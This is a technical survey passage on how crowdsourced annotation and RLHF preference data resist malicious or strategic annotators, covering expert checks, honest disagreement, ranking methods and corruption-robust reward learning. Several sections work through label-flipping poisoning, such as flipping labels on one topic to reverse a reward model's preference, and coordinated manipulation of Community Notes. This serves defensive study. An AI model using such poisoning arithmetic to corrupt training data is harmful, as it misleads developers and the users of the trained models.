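A requester needs fewer trusted answers if they choose which items to check. Suppose 40 of 200 annotators are honest and always right, and everyone answers the same items. If more people agree on an answer than there are malicious annotators left (160 at first), at least one of them is honest, so the answer is right. Otherwise, the requester asks an expert and removes everyone who was wrong. Each check removes at least 40 malicious annotators, so four checks are enough to remove all 160. A malicious annotator can avoid removal only by answering the checked items correctly.

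*Efficient PAC Learning from the Crowd* (2017) turns this idea into an algorithm that doesn't need every annotator to answer every question. It assumes that the right answers follow a rule that a program can learn from correctly labelled examples. If about 40% of annotators are perfect, one expert answer is enough. In general, if a fraction α of annotators are perfect, the algorithm uses at most 2/α expert answers, which is at most 20 when a tenth are perfect.

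Zeng and Shen allow honest annotators to make some mistakes and extend the method to pairwise comparisons, in which an annotator says which of two items is more likely to belong to a category. Their guarantee still requires an honest error rate below α/16, which is 1.25% when a fifth of the pool is honest. Honest annotators disagree far more often than that when they compare responses by preference. If they choose the better response 75% of the time, even a fully honest pool wouldn't reach the 80% agreement that the requester in the example needs, and nearly every item would have to go to the expert.

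### Who supplies the trusted judgments

In a feedback project, the trusted source would probably be the developer's own researchers or a few outside specialists. Surge AI's specialists cost $250 an hour. At that rate, and assuming five minutes per rating, 150 ratings would cost about $3,100 and 1,060 would cost $22,000. The 57,500 ratings from the proof would cost $1.2 million. These figures are for one guarantee covering the whole dataset. A requester who wanted the same assurance in each of 30 subjects would need 30 sets of these ratings and enough annotators in every subject.

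None of the three papers by Charikar, Steinhardt, Valiant and Meister reports using its algorithm on a real annotation project. Two reviewers of *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* asked for a test on real data. *Toward a Robust Crowd-labeling Framework using Expert Evaluation and Pairwise Comparison* (2016) describes a simpler method that also has experts label a few representative items and uses their labels to judge the annotators after the work is done.

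The trusted source doesn't always have to be perfect. *Avoiding Imposters and Delinquents* allows the manager's ratings to be noisy as long as they are right on average, because random mistakes cancel out over many ratings. But if the manager consistently overrates long and friendly answers, the algorithm will select annotators who share this taste and apply it to thousands of items that the manager never saw. Methods that remove annotators tolerate mistakes even less well. In the example with four checks, one wrong answer from the expert could remove all 40 honest annotators, and an expert who is 95% accurate has a 19% chance of making at least one mistake in four checks.

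These algorithms find a group of annotators who agree with the trusted source, whether or not that source is honest. Meister and Valiant describe a harmless use of this property. A company with a large database of customer ratings could hire a few students to rate some products, then recover what students in general think of the rest. If the hired raters were instead working with the malicious annotators, the same calculation would recover the malicious annotators' answers.

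To guard against this, the requester could ask three experts to judge each item and use the majority answer. If each has an independent 1% chance of being malicious, the chance that at least two are is only 0.03%. But two malicious experts are enough to control every answer, and the three may not be independent if the same vendor supplied them all. Someone would have to check the experts, and someone else would have to check that person. This checking can end only with a person the requester trusts for other reasons, such as a long-standing employee, or with a test that doesn't depend on anyone's opinion, such as running a piece of code. The algorithms still help because the requester needs this kind of trust in only a handful of people, instead of more than half of the pool.

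### Items that the trusted source misses or can't judge

Random checks can easily miss a small attack. Suppose malicious annotators want to control only 10 of 3,000 items. If the requester rates 150 random items, there is a 60% chance that none of the 10 is among them. Even if the attackers succeed on all 10, the overall error is far below what the guarantees allow. Meister and Valiant show that this weakness can be unavoidable. In one of their examples, the right answer to every item is yes, but the requester can't tell from the data that any particular item isn't a no. To be sure of every answer, the requester would have to verify nearly all of them.

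It helps to check the items on which the candidate answers disagree. If two candidates differ on only 10 of 3,000 items, an expert can judge all 10. This is harder with preference comparisons, because honest disagreement will produce many other differences.

No choice of checks helps with items that the expert can't judge. Suppose that 300 of the 3,000 items are proofs too long for anyone to verify, or forecasts of events that haven't happened yet. The malicious annotators lie on these 300 items and answer the other 2,700 as well as the honest annotators do. The two groups then look equally good on every item the expert can check, so their record on those items gives no basis for deciding whom to believe about the 300. The requester may notice that the groups disagree about the 300 items, and can discard them or wait for the outcomes of the forecasts.

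## When honest annotators disagree with one another

Expert checks and gold questions compare an annotator's answers with a standard. There may be no such standard for a poem or a neutral summary of the arguments about gun control, and without one, a minority vote is not evidence of ignorance, carelessness or malice.

Honest disagreement makes malicious annotators harder to find, because investigators would naturally start with whoever disagrees with the majority most often. Suppose a pool has 100 annotators. Most honest ones side with the majority on 75% of comparisons, but 20 honest annotators have a stronger preference for short answers and side with it on only 60%. Five malicious annotators share the usual taste but reverse their answers on the 5% of comparisons that mention a certain company, so they side with the majority 72.5% of the time. Over 400 comparisons, chance alone typically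 moves such a rate by about two percentage points. The malicious annotators are therefore hard to distinguish from most honest ones, and an investigation would start with the 20 who prefer short answers.

Any cut-off strict enough to catch the malicious annotators would remove the honest dissenters first. Removing those dissenters would raise the malicious share from 5% to 6.25% and bias the data toward long answers.

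### How often annotators agree

*The Human Factor* (Páez Franco, 2024) cites the 2022 agreement rates of 63% at Anthropic and 73% at OpenAI as evidence that conflicting feedback is normal.

Newer projects with small, selected groups of annotators still report plenty of disagreement. *Omni-Reward* discarded 15% of its items because of it, and *MER 2026* discarded 62% of its test items. These figures come from different tasks and measure different things, so they don't show whether agreement is rising or falling. Discarding disputed items also means the published data overstates how much the annotators agreed.

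Annotators may have a low agreement rate because their tastes differ or because they read the instructions differently. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026), in *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences*, point out that "helpful" may mean informative to one annotator and emotionally supportive to another. Each can apply their own reading consistently and still disagree with the other. Rewriting the instructions would reduce this kind of disagreement, but not disagreement caused by differences in taste.

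### Annotators who disagree with themselves

Some annotators have no settled preference to report. Ghafouri and colleagues looked for them in two datasets scored on a 100-point scale. In PRISM, people rated chatbot responses, and in PluriHarms, 100 people rated how harmful it would be to answer various prompts. The researchers paired very similar items rated by the same person and called a pair inconsistent if its scores differed by at least 15 points.

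The median annotator was inconsistent on 56% of their pairs in PRISM and 37% in PluriHarms. If people picked scores at random from the whole scale, about 72% of pairs would be inconsistent, so the PRISM figure is not far from chance. The overall PRISM rate is less certain, because it is 20% in the main text (136 of 683 pairs) but 55% in an appendix (24,138 of 43,933 pairs) at the same similarity threshold.

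In 44 of the PRISM cases, the prompt and the response were identical both times. One annotator rated the same reply to "Hello" at 10, 50 and 100 on three occasions. The researchers judged that the annotator had no real preference in 57% of these cases and had made one up on the spot in another 32%. These cases were chosen for their inconsistency, so the percentages don't show how common such answers are overall.

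In PluriHarms, annotators sometimes gave very different scores to the same request when it was reworded. One annotator gave 100 to a request for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems and zero to a reworded version. For pairs of prompts that the researchers considered equivalent, 17% of the differences between an annotator's two scores exceeded 30 points. This part of the study used only seven pairs, and one researcher decided which were equivalent.

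These people would look unreliable compared with their colleagues, although nothing suggests they meant harm. Repeating some items can help detect them with little extra work. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest repeating 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, with at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. But a malicious annotator who always favours the same company will give the same answer twice, and will look more reliable than many honest colleagues.

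### What happens when inconsistent raters are removed

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that, for 18.6% of prompts, filtering out the most inconsistent annotators reversed the majority's verdict on whether the prompt was harmful. A requester's choice of filter can therefore change nearly one label in five, even when no one is attacking the data.

For this test, the researchers measured inconsistency differently. They grouped the PluriHarms prompts into themes, such as self-harm or privacy. For each annotator, they divided the variance of the scores within a theme by the variance expected in a random sample of the same number of that person's scores. A ratio near one means the theme made no difference to how the person scored. They then split the annotators at the median ratio, repeatedly drew panels of five, and counted a prompt as harmful if most of the panel scored it above 50.

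An appendix reports that the verdict changed on 17 prompts when only the more consistent half voted, and on 11 when only the less consistent half did. It doesn't explain how these counts relate to the 18.6%.

The filter changed verdicts partly because the two halves of the annotators had different standards. The more consistent half rated prompts as 13 points more harmful on average than the other half. Removing either half would move the overall average by only about half that much, though the paper's abstract presents the full gap as the effect of filtering.

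It isn't clear that the stricter half was more reliable. Prompts on the same theme can vary widely in how dangerous they are. One annotator might give 90 to everything about hacking. Another might give 20 to a question about how researchers find security flaws and 95 to a request for working malware. The second annotator gets the higher inconsistency ratio, although they may have read the prompts more carefully. A malicious annotator who gave zero to every prompt about hacking would get a ratio of zero on that theme, which is the best possible.

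The ratios also had no gap separating good annotators from bad ones, and demographic and psychological traits explained almost none of the variation. Ghafouri and colleagues leave open whether filtering by consistency produces better reward models.

### A lower breakdown point when honest participants differ

*Robust Distributed Learning* (Allouah, Guerraoui and colleagues, 2023) shows how differences between honest participants lower the number of malicious ones that distributed training can tolerate. Each of n computers holds its own data. At every step, it sends a central server a gradient, a list of numbers describing how the shared model should change to fit that computer's data better. Up to f of the computers are malicious and may send anything.

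The differences among honest computers are measured with two constants, G and B. If gᵢ is the gradient of honest computer i and g is the average honest gradient, then at every possible setting of the model

average of ‖gᵢ − g‖² ≤ G² + B²‖g‖².

The left-hand side is the variance of the honest gradients. G covers the disagreement that remains when the model is already the best compromise and the average gradient is zero. B describes how much the disagreement can grow as the average gradient does. Allouah and colleagues prove that no algorithm can guarantee a useful result unless the malicious share is below

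1/(2 + B²).

If B is zero, the limit is the usual one half. If B is one, it is one third.

To illustrate B, suppose only a share q of the honest participants have an opinion on some question, and that these participants all send the same gradient while the rest send zero. The variance of the gradients divided by the square of their average is then (1 − q)/q, so B² must be at least that large if G is negligible.

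| Honest participants with an opinion (q) | B² | Breakdown point |
|---|---|---|
| 100% | 0 | 50% |
| 50% | 1 | 33% |
| 25% | 3 | 20% |
| 10% | 9 | 9% |

In each row, the attackers reach the limit when they match the number of honest participants with an opinion. The proof uses nearly the same situation. With 100 participants, 20 honest ones might want a setting of zero, 20 malicious ones might want a distant value just as strongly, and the other 60 might barely care. The server would receive the same messages if the first two groups swapped roles, so it can't determine which group to follow.

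Even when the malicious share is below the limit, some error remains. The minimum error is proportional to G² and to f/(n − (2 + B²)f). When B = 1, raising the malicious share from 10% to 30% makes this minimum 21 times as large.

Allouah and colleagues also tested an extreme case with images of handwritten digits, in which each honest computer held examples of only one digit. All four robust aggregation rules they tried, including the trimmed mean and the median, failed once more than a quarter of the computers were malicious.

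1/(2 + B²) isn't a reliable limit for a pool of annotators. Malicious computers can send gradients of any size and change them at every step, while an annotator comparing two responses can only choose one of them. Ordinary reward-model training also pools the labels instead of computing a separate gradient for each person. The proof covers models with a single best setting and a bowl-shaped loss, which large neural networks don't have.

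The argument about swapped roles still applies. If 60 of 100 annotators have no preference and toss a coin, 20 malicious annotators can cancel out the 20 honest ones who have a preference. This is the same limit as for a majority vote in which 60% of annotators are careless and the other honest ones make no mistakes. The 60 give no protection on that item, even if they are conscientious people who don't mind which poem the model writes.

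### Sincere tastes and strategic answers

An annotator may also misreport a real preference. Someone who wants a chatbot to be briefer and expects other annotators to favour long answers might always choose the shorter response, even when they think the longer one is better. *Strategyproof Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Kleine Buening, Gan and colleagues, 2025) studies annotators who misreport to bring the trained model closer to their own preferences. A method is strategyproof if no annotator can gain by misreporting, whatever the others report.

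One of their examples has two annotators. To make it concrete, suppose the first cares only about detail and the second only about warmth. Response A scores 0.5 on both qualities, and response B scores 0.75 on detail and zero on warmth. The training method estimates how much each annotator values each quality and picks the response with the highest total value. If both are honest, A wins by 1 to 0.75. If the first annotator pretends to dislike warmth as much as they like detail, A's total falls to 0.5 and B wins with 0.75. The first annotator gains 0.25 and the second loses 0.5.

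Kleine Buening and colleagues construct a much worse case, in which all annotators but one mildly prefer the same response. The remaining annotator pretends to care very strongly about a feature that nobody values, and the method picks a response that is almost worthless to everyone. This works because the Bradley–Terry model infers the strength of a preference from how consistently an annotator chooses. An annotator who always picks the response with more of a feature appears to value that feature far more than one who does so 60% of the time.

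The method in this example, Pessimistic Social Welfare, is a research proposal that estimates each annotator's preferences separately. Ordinary training pools all the labels and may reward strategic answers. According to An and Du (2026), in *Open Problems in Differentiable Social Choice*, common forms of preference training amount to a voting rule called the Borda count, intentionally or not. Under this rule, a response earns a point for each alternative that a voter ranks below it, so a voter can help their favourite by ranking its strongest rival last.

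### What resistance to manipulation costs

Kleine Buening and colleagues prove that, in the worst case, any fully strategyproof method with k annotators may achieve only 1/k of the total value that the best response would give. The proof relies on the Gibbard–Satterthwaite theorem, according to which letting one fixed voter decide is the only strategyproof voting rule without an element of chance when there are at least three possible outcomes. Suppose ten annotators each have a different favourite, worth 1 to them and nothing to the others, and all have the same second choice, worth 0.99 to each. The second choice has a total value of 9.9, but a rule that follows one annotator picks that annotator's favourite, which has a total value of 1.

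Their remedy avoids this result by also assuming that everyone's preferences are a weighted sum of known features and that the developer can adjust each feature of the model's behaviour independently. The method estimates every annotator's weights and takes the median for each feature. To allow for uncertainty, it chooses the behaviour that does best under the least favourable plausible weights.

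As with ratings, taking the median removes most of the benefit of exaggeration. An annotator whose weight for warmth is already below the median can't lower the median by reporting an even lower weight.

Some incentive to misreport remains, because the estimates are imprecise. If each annotator makes n comparisons and there are d features, the most that anyone can gain shrinks roughly as √(d/n). The guaranteed loss of quality, ignoring constants and the coverage of the data, is about

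√(d/k) + k√(d/n).

The first term falls as more annotators join, but the second rises. To keep the second term constant when the number of annotators doubles, each annotator has to make four times as many comparisons, or eight times as many in total. In NVIDIA's pool, each person made only about 19 to 32 judgments on average, which is far too few to estimate each person's tastes separately.

A strategyproof method also doesn't stop people who want the model to be worse. It gives them no reason to misstate their preferences, but it still counts those preferences like everyone else's.

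### When ordinary training becomes strategyproof

In *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026) identify conditions under which ordinary pooled training is strategyproof. They also assume that preferences are weighted sums of known features. They show that if the training questions match those users later ask, the trained model has the same average effect on people's welfare as a lottery. For each question, the lottery randomly picks one of the annotators who labelled it and gives the answer that annotator would choose.

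In such a lottery, an annotator who always chooses the response they prefer can't gain by lying, because a lie matters only when they are drawn, and then it gives them the worse response. Someone who chooses their preferred response only 60% of the time could gain by choosing it every time. Pooled training therefore becomes strategyproof only in the limit where annotators answer without randomness.

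This is consistent with Kleine Buening and colleagues, whose examples concern methods that estimate how strongly each person feels. In the lottery, strength of feeling affects the result only through the choice a person makes. But the scores for "Hello" suggest that real annotators are far from the limit. The training questions may also differ from users' questions, especially if annotators write their own prompts.

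The comparison with a lottery also suggests that malicious labels influence a pooled model in proportion to their share, so there is no sudden breakdown. If 5% of the labels on every question are malicious, they decide 5% of the draws. This applies only to a model that gives each response with its fitted probability. If a developer trains the model to prefer the highest-scoring response, the result is closer to a majority decision, in which a small change in the votes can reverse the answer.

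The lottery also has a drawback, because it ignores how much people care. Suppose 95 people slightly prefer response A, by one point each, and five strongly prefer B, by 20 points each. B has the higher total value, but the lottery picks A 95% of the time, which is worse on average than tossing a coin. Wojtowicz and colleagues prove that such a lottery can do arbitrarily badly relative to the best choice. In their tests on four sets of real preferences, including 2,387 people's choices between chatbot responses, the loss was limited because few questions had this pattern.

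### Requiring agreement across camps

Community Notes, the system that adds context written by volunteers to posts on the social network X, takes a different approach to honest disagreement. Other volunteers rate each note, and X shows it only if people who usually disagree both find it helpful. The basic model predicts a rating, from 0 for unhelpful to 1 for helpful, as

overall average + rater's generosity + note's helpfulness + (rater's position × note's position).

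The system estimates all these numbers from the ratings. Raters don't have to declare their political views, because the system gives similar positions to people who rate many notes alike. If only one camp likes a note, the last term accounts for most of that support, and the note's own helpfulness stays low. X's basic threshold for showing a note is a helpfulness of about 0.4.

A simplified example shows how this rule affects coordinated raters. Suppose there are two camps with positions +1 and −1, the overall average is 0.4, and all raters are equally generous. A note's helpfulness is then the average of the two camps' approval rates, minus 0.4. The two approval rates must therefore average at least 80%, and each camp counts equally, however many of its members voted.

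Suppose 90 members of the first camp and ten of the second rate a note, and 90% of the first camp and 10% of the second approve. The average rating is 0.82, which would pass a threshold of 0.8. Under the cross-camp rule, the note's helpfulness is 0.1, and X would not show it. To get it shown, attackers would need 20 accounts with a record of voting like the second camp.

Suppressing a good note is much easier. If 90% of each camp approves, the note's helpfulness is 0.5. Suppose three attackers, about 3% of the raters, pose as members of the second camp and vote against the note. That camp's approval falls to 9 in 13, or 69%, and the note's helpfulness falls to just under 0.4. With a plain average and the same threshold, suppressing the note would take 13 attackers, or about 12% of the raters.

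The vulnerability comes from the small number of raters in the second camp. If each camp supplied 50 raters, suppressing the note would take 13 attackers under either rule. The real system also penalises extreme estimates and applies further checks, so these percentages illustrate the mechanism but don't predict how many accounts an attacker would need on X.

A requester could apply the same rule to preference comparisons and accept a label only if annotators who usually like short answers and those who usually like long ones choose the same response. A coalition in one camp then couldn't get a label accepted on its own. But the rule would also remove many questions on which honest people disagree, and it requires several labels per item and a long record for each annotator. If three annotators from the smaller camp block a label, the requester can't tell from their votes whether they are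 attackers or honest people who disliked the response.

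## Guarantees for rankings and reward models learned from comparisons

Developers usually collect preference comparisons to rank several models or to train a reward model. Each score depends on many comparisons, so a false label on one pair can change the scores of other items. An honest majority on a single pair therefore does not guarantee accurate scores for the items in that pair.

Nearly all the guarantees assume the Bradley–Terry model, in which the chance of preferring one response to another depends only on the gap between their scores. If annotators prefer the better response with probability p, the gap is ln(p/(1 − p)), so a 75% preference corresponds to a gap of 1.10.

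### Labels flipped at random

If someone flips 20% of the labels at random, the better response wins 0.8 × 0.75 + 0.2 × 0.25 = 65% of the time, and the estimated gap shrinks from 1.10 to 0.62.

| Labels flipped | Estimated gap for a true 55% preference | For a true 75% preference | For a true 95% preference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.20 | 1.10 | 2.94 |
| 10% | 0.16 | 0.85 | 1.82 |
| 20% | 0.12 | 0.62 | 1.21 |
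| 30% | 0.08 | 0.41 | 0.75 |
| 40% | 0.04 | 0.20 | 0.36 |
| 50% | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Randomly flipping comparisons at a rate below one half doesn't reverse the order of two responses, but it shrinks the gap between their rewards, which determines how far training changes the model. With a penalty weight of one, ideal training triples the odds of the better response over the worse one when the gap is 1.10, but multiplies them by only 1.86 when the gap is 0.62.

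Flipped labels shrink large score gaps proportionally more than small ones, which can reverse the order of items that nobody compared directly. Suppose annotators compare response X with Z, Y with W, and W with Z. X scores 4 points above Z. Y scores 1.9 points above W, and W scores 1.9 above Z, so Y is 3.8 points above Z and 0.2 below X. If 20% of labels are flipped, X appears to be 1.32 points above Z, while the two smaller gaps appear as about 0.95 each, which puts Y 1.91 points above Z. Y now ranks above X, and collecting more labels does not correct the order.

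A requester who knows the flip rate can recover the true preference. Suh, Tan and Zhao (2016), in *Adversarial Top-K Ranking*, subtract the flip rate from the observed preference and divide by one minus twice the flip rate. In the example, (0.65 − 0.2)/0.6 gives the original 75%.

### Flips concentrated on one topic

An attacker can do far more harm with the same number of flips by choosing which labels to flip. Suppose 2,000 of 100,000 comparisons concern one topic, and honest annotators prefer the better response 75% of the time on every topic. If the attacker flips 2,000 labels at random across the whole dataset, the preference falls to 74% and the reward gap falls from 1.10 to 1.05. If the attacker instead flips every label on the one topic, the preference on that topic falls to 25% and the gap to −1.10. The reward model learns to score the worse response higher on that topic, although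 98% of all the labels are unchanged.

The attacker can reverse the preference by flipping just over 500 of the 2,000 comparisons, which is just over 0.5% of the dataset. About 1,500 of the comparisons favour the better response and 500 favour the worse one, so flipping 500 of the 1,500 produces a tie, and flipping any more gives the worse response a majority.

### Rankings with malicious voters

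Suh and colleagues study how to find the K best of n items, such as the ten best of 100 chatbots. Their malicious voters form the same judgments as honest ones but report the opposite, which has the same effect as random flips. If a share ε of voters is malicious and the requester knows ε, the number of comparisons needed is proportional to

n ln n / ((1 − 2ε)²Δ²),

where Δ measures how far the last item in the top K is ahead of the next one. They prove that no method can do better by more than a constant factor.

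The requester can therefore find the top K at any malicious share ε below one half, but needs many more comparisons as ε approaches that limit. Compared with an honest pool, the requester needs 2.8 times as many comparisons if 20% of voters are malicious, 25 times as many at 40%, and 2,500 times as many at 49%. If the requester has to estimate ε from the votes, the bound on comparisons for Suh and colleagues' method grows with the fourth power of 1/(1 − 2ε), which is a factor of 625 at 40%. They leave open whether a better method could avoid these extra comparisons.

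*Byzantine Spectral Ranking* (Datar, Rajkumar and Augustine, 2022) allows much stronger attackers, who know the true scores and the honest votes and can coordinate any answers. The paper first tests Rank Centrality, a standard method that simulates a random walk from item to item. The walk tends to move from losers to winners, and an item's estimated score is the share of time the walk spends on it. If a constant share of voters always picks the item with the lower true score, the method's error doesn't disappear with more data.

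In a simulation with 200 items, such voters made the ranking essentially random when they were about 30% of all voters. This is close to the majority-vote limit of 1 − 1/(2p), where p is the probability that an honest voter picks the higher-scored item. In the simulation, p would be about 69% on average, which gives a limit of about 28%.

The new method tolerates any malicious share below one half. Each voter compares one item with a batch of others. The method checks every possible pattern of favouring some items in the batch and opposing others, and removes voters who are far from the median if there are too many of them. Malicious voters keep their votes only if they stay close to the honest voters or are few, and either way they do little damage. The limit is higher than for a majority vote because the requester sees several answers from the same person, as in the Dawid–Skene model. Datar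 and colleagues also prove that no method can tolerate a malicious share of one half, for the same reason as in a simple vote.

The guarantee requires many more votes than requesters normally collect. For 100 items, it requires more than 250 votes on each pair if 10% of voters are malicious, and more than 4,100 if 40% are. The thresholds in the proof are also so high that the filter would have no effect with fewer than about 10²¹ items. Datar and colleagues used much lower thresholds in their experiments and got about half the error of Rank Centrality.

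They also assume that all honest voters share one set of scores, so the filter might remove honest people with unusual tastes.

### Rankings with altered results

*Rank Aggregation from Pairwise Comparisons in the Presence of Adversarial Corruptions* (Agarwal, Agarwal and colleagues, 2020) considers an attacker who rewrites a pair's whole result rather than adding false votes to it. The attacker can also delete results or invent new ones.

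One of their examples has five items, which could be chatbots, with strengths of 7, 14, 14, 14 and 21. An item's chance of winning is its strength divided by the total strength of the pair. Voters have compared seven of the ten possible pairs, and three of these comparisons are between one of the first two chatbots and one of the other three. The attacker changes only these three results. The data then fit strengths of 14, 28, 8, 8 and 12 perfectly, so the change can't be detected from the data. The weakest chatbot moves up to second place, and the second one listed moves up to first.

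Agarwal and colleagues prove that the true scores can be recovered if and only if, for every way of dividing the items into two groups, more than half of the compared pairs that link the groups are intact. This assumes that the intact results are exact, as they would be with unlimited votes.

If the requester chooses the pairs at random, the condition holds as long as the attacker has altered less than one quarter of each item's results. The limit is one quarter, not one half, because the attacker can divide the items into two equal groups and alter only comparisons between them. These make up about half of each item's comparisons, so altering half of them means altering only about a quarter of the item's results.

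Real comparisons are often much less evenly spread. Agarwal and colleagues found that changing a single result could cause failure in either of two datasets used in earlier research, GIF and YouTube. A new chatbot that annotators have compared with only one other chatbot is just as vulnerable, because its place in the ranking depends entirely on that result.

Their algorithm for finding altered results checks loops of comparisons. If A beats B by two to one and B beats C by two to one, the Bradley–Terry model implies that A beats C by four to one. If C beats A in the data, at least one of the three results is wrong. The algorithm removes the results whose alteration would best explain such contradictions.

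The proof holds when the altered share is at most ln(np)/(125 ln n), where np is the average number of comparisons per item. This bound is never more than 0.8%, far below the theoretical limit of 25%. In experiments, the algorithm tolerated considerably more, including in some that used real preferences, which may not follow the Bradley–Terry model exactly.

### Reward models with false labels

A ranking has one score per item, but a reward model has to score any response to any prompt. It is usually trained on pairs with only one label each.

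Bukharin, Hong and colleagues (2024), in *Robust Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, propose a method called R³M, which treats false labels as rare outliers. It adds a separate correction δᵢ to each label i:

P(label i) = σ(score of chosen response − score of rejected response + δᵢ),

where σ(x) = 1/(1 + e^(−x)). Training fits the scores and the corrections together, but charges a penalty of λ|δᵢ| for each correction, so most of them stay at zero.

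R³M limits how strongly any one label can pull on the scores. In ordinary training, the pull is one minus the probability that the current model gives the label, so a label given a 5% chance has a pull of 0.95. R³M caps the pull at λ. If λ is 0.5, even the most surprising label pulls no harder than a label on a pair that the model scores equally.

Suppose s of the n labels are false. Bukharin and colleagues prove that the average squared error in the score gaps, measured over the training comparisons, is at most a constant times s/n, plus the error that would remain with clean data. This bound goes to zero only if the number of false labels grows more slowly than the dataset, for example from 100 in 10,000 labels (1%) to 1,000 in a million (0.1%). But if 5% of annotators are malicious and everyone does the same amount of work, the share of false labels stays at 5% however many labels the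 requester buys.

The guarantee also concerns an average error, which can stay small even when an attack causes a large error on one topic. If the attacker reverses a gap of 1.10 on a topic that makes up 2% of the data, the error on that topic is 2.20, but the average squared error is only about 0.1.

Mandal, Kamalaruban and colleagues (2024), in *Corruption Robust Offline Reinforcement Learning with Human Feedback*, consider an attacker who sees the whole dataset and can change both the labels and the recorded features of the responses in a share ε of the comparisons. The basic method fits the scores, sets aside the share ε of comparisons that fit worst, and repeats. If the data may be sparse in places, it then computes a range of plausible scores and chooses the model behaviour that does best under the least favourable scores in that range.

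Removing the comparisons that fit worst exaggerates the majority preference even when every annotator is honest. Suppose 75 of 100 honest labels favour the better response. The dissenting labels fit worst, so removing 5% of the labels leaves 75 out of 95 in favour. The apparent preference rises from 75% to 79%, and the gap from 1.10 to 1.32.

Mandal and colleagues measure the remaining error by how much worse the trained model is than the best possible one. Coverage, which is how well the dataset represents the important differences between responses, determines how this error depends on ε. With full coverage, the bound is proportional to ε·exp(√ln(1/ε)), which behaves almost like ε when ε is tiny. Under weaker coverage conditions, it is proportional to √ε or to the fourth root of ε.

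| Corrupted share (ε) | Full coverage | Bound proportional to √ε | Bound proportional to the fourth root of ε |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 0.014 | 0.03 | 0.18 |
| 1% | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.32 |
| 5% | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.47 |

These numbers leave out other factors, so they show only how quickly the bounds shrink. Even full coverage gives a clear advantage only when ε is well below 2%.

The factors omitted from the √ε bound can be very large, because the bound also grows as d^1.5, where d is the number of features that determine the reward. In this model, the true rewards of two single responses can differ by at most 2√d. With 1,000 features and the other constants set to one, the bound is smaller than that maximum, and so guarantees something, only if the share ε is below about four in a million.

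### Several agents, rare failures and direct optimization

Three papers from 2026 extend these ideas to other kinds of training. *Corruption-robust Offline Multi-agent Reinforcement Learning From Human Feedback* (Nika, Mandal and colleagues, 2026) studies several agents that act together, such as self-driving cars, each with its own preferences. The attacker may alter a share ε of the data, for any ε below one half. The error is the sum of what each agent could gain by changing only its own behaviour. It again grows almost like ε with full coverage and like √ε with weaker coverage, and both bounds are proportional to the number of agents. The methods for finding a full equilibrium are too slow to use in practice, so the paper also gives a faster one that finds a weaker kind of equilibrium.

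Ni and Lai (2026), in *Robust Risk-Sensitive Reinforcement Learning from Corrupted Human Feedback*, study training that aims to avoid rare bad outcomes, and judge a model by its average result in the worst share α of cases. The learner gets one comparison in each of K rounds. An attacker sees each honest label before deciding whether to flip it, and can flip at most C labels in total. The learner has to know an upper bound on C. It gives less weight to comparisons that involve features it still knows little about, because a false label there would move its estimates most.

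The total loss over all rounds has one part proportional to √(K/α), which remains even when all labels are honest, and another proportional to C/α, which comes from flipped labels. If the requester cares about the worst 5% of cases (α = 0.05) instead of average performance, the part from flipped labels is 20 times as large, while the other part is only about 4.5 times as large. Flipped labels can do this much harm because they may all concern cases in that 5%.

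*Robust Direct Preference Optimization under Preference Label-Flip Attacks* (Yang, Xu and Lai, 2026) applies trimming to Direct Preference Optimization, which doesn't use a separate reward model. In the paper's simplified setting, flipping a label changes that comparison's contribution to training by a fixed amount, which the requester can calculate in advance. If the attacker can flip at most k labels, the paper's method removes the k comparisons whose flips would do the most damage, without trying to identify which labels are false.

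The guarantee adds the harm from surviving flips to the harm from discarding useful comparisons. Suppose there are 10,000 comparisons and at most 500 flips. Flipping one of the 500 most influential comparisons changes the total training signal by 2 units, and flipping any other changes it by at most 1. Without trimming, the attacker can move the average signal by at most 0.10. Trimming reduces this to 0.05, but discarding comparisons can add up to 0.15 under the general bound, for a total of 0.20. Trimming therefore improves the guarantee only if the discarded comparisons would have taught the model roughly the same things as the rest.

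### What "tolerates" means

| Work | Who corrupts | What they corrupt | Tolerated amount | Remaining error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Suh and colleagues | Voters who report the opposite of their judgment | Their own votes | Below 50% of voters | None, with enough comparisons |
| Datar and colleagues | Colluding voters who know everything | Their own votes | Below 50% of voters | Shrinks slowly as the number of items grows |
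| Agarwal and colleagues | Someone who can edit the data | Whole results for pairs of items | Below 25% of each item's results in theory, at most 0.8% for the proven algorithm | Only ordinary sampling error |
| Bukharin and colleagues | Anyone | Labels | A number that grows more slowly than the dataset | Average squared error proportional to the false share |
| Mandal and colleagues | Someone who sees the whole dataset | Labels and features | A share ε, known in advance | Grows almost like ε, or like √ε or its fourth root |
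| Nika and colleagues | Someone who sees the whole dataset | Labels and features | A share ε below 50%, known in advance | Grows almost like ε, or like √ε |
| Ni and Lai | Someone who sees each honest label | Labels | Up to C flips, with C known in advance | Total loss grows as C/α |
| Yang and colleagues | Someone who chooses which labels to flip | Labels | Up to k flips, with k known in advance | Grows with k |

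In the ranking results, more data can eventually remove the error caused by a tolerated attack, but in the training results, a fixed share of false labels causes an error that remains however large the dataset becomes. Saying that a training method "tolerates 5%" means only that its error with 5% false labels has a known upper bound, which may be too large to be useful.

The difference comes from how much the requester can cross-check. In Datar and colleagues' setting, the requester can compare a voter with other voters, and in Agarwal and colleagues' setting, a result with other results in the same loop. A requester with one untraceable label per pair can do neither. If an attacker controls 5% of the labels on every kind of comparison and the observed preference is 75%, the true gap could be anywhere from 1.03 to 1.32, however many labels the requester collects.

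The true score gap is even less certain when preferences are strong. If 95% of comparisons favor one option, the honest annotators could be unanimous, in which case the gap has no upper limit. The proofs therefore assume that scores are bounded, so that no honest choice is nearly certain.

### Linear rewards and good coverage

All the work on training except that of Bukharin and colleagues assumes a linear model, in which the reward, or the score that the language model itself gives a response, is a weighted sum of features that the requester knows in advance. Nika and colleagues say they know of no suitable method for fitting more general reward functions to corrupted preferences. Bukharin and colleagues prove their theorem for a finite list of prompts and responses. They expect their analysis to extend to smooth reward functions that neural networks can approximate, but their theorem doesn't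 cover these.

Real reward models are large neural networks that learn their features during training. Malicious labels could therefore change which features a model uses as well as the weight it gives them, and none of these proofs covers that.

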